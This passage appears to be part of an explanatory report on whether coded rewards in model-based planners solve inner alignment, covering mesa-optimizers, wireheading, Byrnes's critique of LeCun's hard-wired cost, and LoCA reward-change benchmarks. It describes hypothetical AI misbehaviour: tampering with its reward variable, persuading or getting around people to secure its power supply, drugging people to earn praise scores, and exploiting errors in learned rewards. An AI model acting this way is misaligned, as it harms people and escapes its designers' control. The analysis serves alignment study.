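The failures in these experiments are mostly harmless, such as a cube in the wrong place or an agent on the wrong side of a wall. Planners controlled robots only in simulation. Alrasheed and colleagues also used recordings from a real robot, but only to see how the model ranked actions it had already taken. Tran and Yu caution that their benchmark results don't establish safety in the real world.

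The studies measured task success or return, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a planner predicts a safe outcome and then causes damage. The glass-door robot is an invented example of how such an accident could happen.

A direct test would have the world model predict collisions as well as progress, let the planner choose only among plans with no predicted collision, and measure how often the chosen plans cause collisions. It would need to compare that rate with the rate for plans picked at random from the same set. Suppose 300 plans have no predicted collision and three of them would cause a crash. A random choice crashes 1% of the time. But if the model omits an obstacle in the way of those three and therefore predicts that they are the fastest, a planner that picks the fastest plan will crash every time.

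## Whether an explicit reward solves inner alignment

A planner can crash into an obstacle missing from its model even when its reward function is a few lines of readable code. This matters because some people hope that an explicit reward solves inner alignment. That hope combines three claims:

- The planner has no hidden goal, meaning no second goal that it picked up in training.
- Its goal is therefore the written reward.
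- Its behavior will therefore serve the written reward.

A planner without a hidden goal may still act partly on something other than the written reward, such as outdated estimates of what different places are worth. Even if it acts only on the written reward, it may earn very little of it.

### Rewards that agree on every sample

The case for explicit rewards starts from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the agent only samples of the reward. In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked how to do deep reinforcement learning without relying purely on such samples. His worry, as summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, was that an agent that learns from reward samples alone may never fully work out what it is being rewarded for, and may then behave unacceptably in unfamiliar situations.

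Suppose a robot learns a delivery policy by trial and error and receives a reward of 0.6 each time it brings a parcel to the doormat. The reward function could be one that rewards delivering parcels or one that rewards standing on the doormat. If the robot never drops a parcel in training, the two functions give identical numbers, so the samples provide no evidence for one over the other. The engineers may have had the code for the parcel reward, but training used only the numbers it produced.

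A planner instead applies the same code to every state it predicts, including states that never came up in training. If it predicts that it will stand on the doormat without a parcel, the code returns 0, so the planner doesn't have to infer which of the two rewards the engineers meant.

Hubinger listed some ways to give trained networks more than samples of the reward. One was to let the network use a differentiable copy of the reward function during training, which would also show how small changes in the outcome would change the reward. Another was to fine-tune a language model to turn a description of a reward function into the best actions. The contributor who summarized the question was somewhat skeptical and guessed that adding a copy of the reward function would make a current network harder to train. A planner with a coded reward avoids that difficulty, because no network has to learn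 what the reward is.

### Scores that the planner never looks up

Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, replied that a separate reward could plausibly improve alignment but couldn't solve the whole problem. He was also skeptical that an intelligent agent would consist of separate planning and reward parts.

His main argument is that a reward function specifies the best behavior in every possible situation, which is a huge amount of information, and the planner receives only some of it. The planner's plans are therefore compatible with any other reward function that would have given the same answers to its queries.

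An explicit penalty for a disaster has no effect on a plan if the model doesn't predict the disaster. The warehouse robot's planner looks up the scores for shelf photographs, late delivery and early delivery, but never the score for a broken robot, because its model doesn't predict that the robot will break. The owner could change that score from 0 to −1,000 and the robot would still drive at the glass.

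This objection is strong against the claim that behavior will serve the written reward, but weaker against the claim that the written reward is the goal. Training has to settle somehow whether a policy pursues parcels or doormats, and the result is built into the policy's weights. The planner has no such choice built in. If its model later predicts a wreck, the reward code scores the wreck correctly and the robot takes the corridor.

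Shah's example is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. For any normal reward function U, there is a function U′ that is like U but gives the highest rank to outcomes where the agent hacks its memory and sets the reward variable to infinity. He argues that the planning part may not get enough information to distinguish U from U′.

Whether this applies to a coded planner depends on its design. Suppose a planner predicts a state in which it has overwritten the reward variable but delivered nothing. If it scores that state by running the delivery code, the score is 0, so it has no reason to tamper. If it instead uses a reward head that learned to predict the number stored in the variable, the score could be enormous. Both designs have a separate reward component, but only the first uses the written rule to score the plan.

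### Whether a coded planner is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself optimizes, such as the maze agent that learns to search for red things instead of doors. Hubinger and his coauthors count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches for options that score high on an explicit objective.

A CEM planner searches, but engineers wrote the search and the objective. Training produced only the world model, and it rewarded accurate predictions, not deliveries. So the planner as a whole is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. This design avoids the inner alignment problem for the delivery reward rather than solving it, because nobody trained anything on that reward.

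The argument covers only the parts that people wrote. A world model could in principle learn to run its own search, although this is speculative. A less speculative problem is that a learned part can influence decisions without searching at all. Matthew Barnett, in a post that the Alignment Newsletter also summarized, objected that the definition of a mesa-optimizer is too narrow. Humans would presumably not meet it, since no part of the brain seems to encode an explicit objective. He also described a small network, trained in a game with chests and keys, that does no search but learns to go to the nearest key, which amounts to maximizing keys. Shah strongly agreed, but noted that Barnett had written the post right after a conversation with him.

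An engineer can't rule out a hidden goal by showing that only handwritten code does the searching. In one of the systems that Alrasheed and colleagues tested, a learned policy proposes eight action sequences and the planner picks among them. If the policy habitually headed for keys, the planner would have to choose among eight ways of heading for keys. An engineer can be most confident that there is no hidden goal when the planner generates its own candidates at random and scores them with code.

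### LeCun's hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design of this general kind for much more capable machines. It describes an agent that searches for actions whose predicted outcomes have a low cost. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the paper's account of the cost leaves the hardest part unsolved.

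The paper's Intrinsic Cost module takes in the current state or a predicted one and returns a single number, the agent's "discomfort". The agent's ultimate goal is to keep this number low over the long run. Engineers hard-wire the module so that it can't learn or be modified from outside, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". It might cover pain, hunger, curiosity, standing upright for a legged robot, and social drives such as enjoying human company and praise. According to Byrnes, the paper and LeCun's public statements present the design as a path to AI that is "controllable and steerable".

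Byrnes first criticizes what engineers would write into the module. If the code for hunger checks the battery, an agent that expects people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply, by persuading them or getting around them. He makes similar arguments about pain and curiosity. In these cases the agent's behavior would keep the written cost very low, but the engineers would have written the wrong cost. This is an outer alignment problem, and an explicit reward doesn't prevent it, though reading the code might help to find it.

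He also objects that nobody knows how to write the social drives as code. A program can read a battery's charge level, but it has no similar reading for human joy. Since the paper gives only a few phrases on this, Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People would rate frames of video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is happy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether a human is in pain. Engineers would train a network on a weighted average of the ratings, freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

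The resulting cost would be separate and unchangeable, but nobody would have written its scoring rule. Freezing a network stops it from drifting but doesn't correct its errors. In Byrnes's example, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain manipulated textures make the frozen network give absurdly high scores. The search has then exploited errors in the reward, just as a planner exploits errors in its world model.

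Better generalization wouldn't fix everything either. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they thank it deliriously. They are in its company, apparently joyful, praising it and free of pain, so raters who answered the five questions literally could give this scene perfect marks. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general type is likely, though not necessarily this one.

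A hard-wired cost can also go wrong if the meaning of its inputs changes, because those inputs are states produced by a learned perception module. Suppose one number in the state tracks whether a person is nearby, and the cost is lower when someone is. If engineers later retrain the perception module, the same number might track the lighting instead. The cost formula would be unchanged, but the agent would now seek out well-lit rooms.

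Byrnes supports his case with reasoning and toy examples, not experiments, and he acknowledges that LeCun may have had a different implementation in mind. He calls the problem unsolved rather than impossible. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

### Old values under a new reward

Byrnes also worries about another component of LeCun's design, the critic, which learns to estimate future costs. Many planners have something similar, usually called a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. It lets a planner look a few steps ahead and estimate the rest. With a horizon of H steps, the score of a plan is

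γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + ... + γᴴr(s_H) + γᴴV(s_H)

Here r is the reward function, s₁ to s_H are the predicted states, γ is the discount factor, and V(s_H) is the estimated value of everything after the last predicted step. An engineer can write r, but V is usually learned from experience.

Swapping the reward replaces the reward function r but not the value function V. Suppose the warehouse robot learned V while photographing shelves, and V is 6.3 at the shelves and 0 in every other state. The engineers then install the delivery reward without changing V.

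| Steps predicted | Shelves | Corridor | Glass door | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.67 | 0.54 | 0.81 | Shelves |
| 5 | 3.72 | 2.21 | 3.32 | Shelves |
| 6 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.80 | Glass door |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.74 | 7.12 | Glass door |

If the robot predicts five or fewer steps ahead, it keeps photographing shelves and delivers nothing. Its reward code is correct, and its false prediction about the door doesn't affect this choice. Anyone who read only the reward function would misjudge what the robot is trying to do, so the written reward is not its goal here.

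The written reward has more influence when the robot looks further ahead. With an accurate world model, the robot would take the corridor once it predicted at least eight steps. With its actual model, it switches from the shelves to the glass door at six steps. Until then, the stale value function had kept it away from the door, where its model is wrong.

Engineers could retrain the value function on the new reward, but it would still be a learned estimate. Byrnes points out that a capable planner considers plans unlike anything in its past. If the value function mistakenly rates one of them as unusually good, the search will tend to find it. He adds that the AI would see this as a clever solution, even though people would see it as exploiting an error.

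### Testing whether agents follow a changed reward

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tests whether agents that learn world models change their behavior when the reward changes. Its test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), is based on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in humans and animals.

The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. Once the agent has mastered this task, the reward at T1 drops to 1. For a while the agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it learns about the drop but sees nothing else. The agent next starts an episode in the middle. If it plans well, it should go to T2 immediately, even though all its recent experience was near T1.

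One version used a 25-by-4 grid with a discount factor of 0.97. A reward then loses half its value after about 23 steps, so an agent should walk up to 22 extra steps to reach the larger of the two rewards. A change at a single point therefore reverses the best direction across most of the grid.

The score, called LoCA regret, measures how much further training the agent needs. Each training step between tests adds the share of test runs that failed to reach T2. If half the runs fail for 1,000 steps and none fail afterwards, the regret is 500. A perfect planner has a regret of 0.

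| Method | LoCA regret on the grid (×1,000) |
|---|---|
| Learned model, recalculates the value of every state | 0.00 |
| Learned model, updates only the current state's value | 1.72 |
| Sarsa, which learns without a model | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, which learns without a model | 39.52 |

The full planner kept its score of 0 even when the researchers made its model learn ten times more slowly. But how far ahead a model predicted did matter. In a separate comparison, a model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1.68, while models that predicted two and five steps ahead had regrets of 24.87 and 34.77. What happens several steps after an action depends on what the agent does in between, so the longer predictions had the old policy built into them, and swapping the reward doesn't remove it.

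van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, which combines a learned model with tree search and had set the state of the art on Atari games. On a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, its regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12 depending on the settings, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa. MuZero therefore adapted faster than a method without a model but far from immediately. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference. The researchers suspect that parts of its model depend on the old policy.

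Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They start the evaluation from anywhere in the environment and check only whether an agent gets close to the best possible return after the change.

On a grid with some random movement, Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two of the model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa's behavior resembles goal misgeneralization because the agent competently pursued what used to be the better reward, while the back-and-forth movement looks like a capability failure. The same change in reward produced both behaviors, and the difference came from how each agent learned and stored values.

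Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a task where a simulated arm has to touch one of two targets, with only small images as input. PlaNet searches with its model when it acts, while DreamerV2 uses a policy trained on imagined rollouts. Neither adapted to the changed reward.

The predictions of DreamerV2's reward head showed why, and PlaNet's were similar. When the researchers kept all the old recordings, the head still overestimated the reward at T1 because most of its data showed the old value. When they cleared the recordings at the change, the head learned the new value at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

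Newer methods overcame much of this, so the failures in 2022 were not inherent in planning with a learned model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a way to discard outdated recordings only in the area that changed, which let PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapt. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that both types of agent adapted when separate models covered different parts of the environment, while the regular versions again failed.

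LoCA is a harder test than a reward swap in one respect, because the agent has to learn from samples both that the task has changed and what the new reward function is. If PlaNet had used a coded reward, an engineer could have replaced the 4 with a 1, and the next search would have used the new number. The results are good evidence that learned reward heads and value functions can keep an agent pursuing an old task, but they provide little evidence about planners that apply a coded reward directly.

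### Coded rewards that become samples again

Sekar and colleagues trained the Plan2Explore agent to explore without a task, then supplied new reward functions for tasks such as standing, walking, running and flipping. During exploration, five networks each predicted the encoding of the next image, and the agent sought out places where their predictions disagreed.

"Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models" tested its agent, Plan2Explore, on 20 simulated control tasks with only 64-by-64-pixel images as input. Without any practice on the tasks, Plan2Explore almost matched Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout training. In a second test, after exploring for 1,000 episodes, it needed only a few more episodes with the reward to become competitive with leading agents.

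This is encouraging evidence that behavior can serve a reward that arrives late. One likely reason is that the exploration sent the agent to places where its predictions were uncertain. A warehouse robot that explored this way in a simulator would have tried the glass door early if its five networks made different predictions about it.

But the finished policy does not use the written reward function. It learned from a reward head, which learned only from the function's scores on recorded episodes. Those scores are samples of the function, so Hubinger's original worry applies again. The head may differ from the written function outside the recorded episodes, and the policy may generalize differently from the head.

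Planners and policies trained in imagination therefore need separate assessments, even when both use a world model.

| System | How it chooses an action | What supplies the score | What engineers have to update after a reward swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Search | Coded distance to a goal image | The goal image |
| PETS | Search | The true reward function | The reward function |
| PlaNet | Search | A learned reward head | The reward head |
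| MuZero | Search | Learned rewards and values | Rewards, values and probably the model, since it was trained for the old task |
| DreamerV2 | Trained policy | A learned reward head and value function, used in training | The reward head, value function and policy |
| Plan2Explore | Trained policy | A coded reward, copied into a reward head for training | The reward head, value function and policy |

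The claim that the written reward is the goal, and that there is no hidden one, is most plausible for PETS, which searches with the true reward function. DINO-WM also applies a coded rule, but the rule compares learned states, so it depends on what those states represent. In DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore, a trained network chooses the actions, so the ordinary inner alignment question remains open.

### The right reward and a wrecked robot

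The original warehouse robot has none of these complications. Engineers wrote its search and its reward, it has no value function, and it applies the delivery reward directly to every outcome it predicts. It has no hidden goal, and its goal is most naturally described as the written reward. It still earns 0 when it could have earned 5.4. Because of model exploitation, then, the claim that behavior will serve the reward can be false even if the other two claims are true.

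A short calculation shows what else that claim requires. Let â be the plan the planner chooses and a* the plan that is really best. The planner chose â because its predicted return was at least as high as that of a*. It follows that

true return lost ≤ (amount by which the model overrates â) + (amount by which it underrates a*)

The robot's model overrates the glass door by 8.1 and is right about the corridor, so the loss can be at most 8.1. The actual loss is 5.4. Making the reward easy to read doesn't reduce either term on the right. Those terms depend on how accurate the model is about two particular plans, and swapping the reward can change which plans those are.

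Someone who calls the crash a capability failure could say that the explicit reward did solve inner alignment. The robot is aligned with the delivery reward but needs a better model of glass. On this view, an inner-aligned robot can still get bad results, just as a well-meaning assistant can still make a bad mistake.

Someone who calls exploiting model errors a goal failure would deny that the robot's goal is the written reward, because the planner maximizes the reward of predicted states. Writing the reward down does not solve inner alignment if the gap between what the robot's designers intended and where the robot heads counts as inner misalignment, as it does in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

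Supporters of a separate category could accept that the robot has the right goal and no hidden one, but they would object to calling the remaining problem a simple lack of knowledge. A planner with the right reward can do worse when it searches harder with the same model, as the planners on the Wall task did. These supporters would therefore want engineers to check the planner's search and model together before using each new reward, even if someone has carefully reviewed the reward code.
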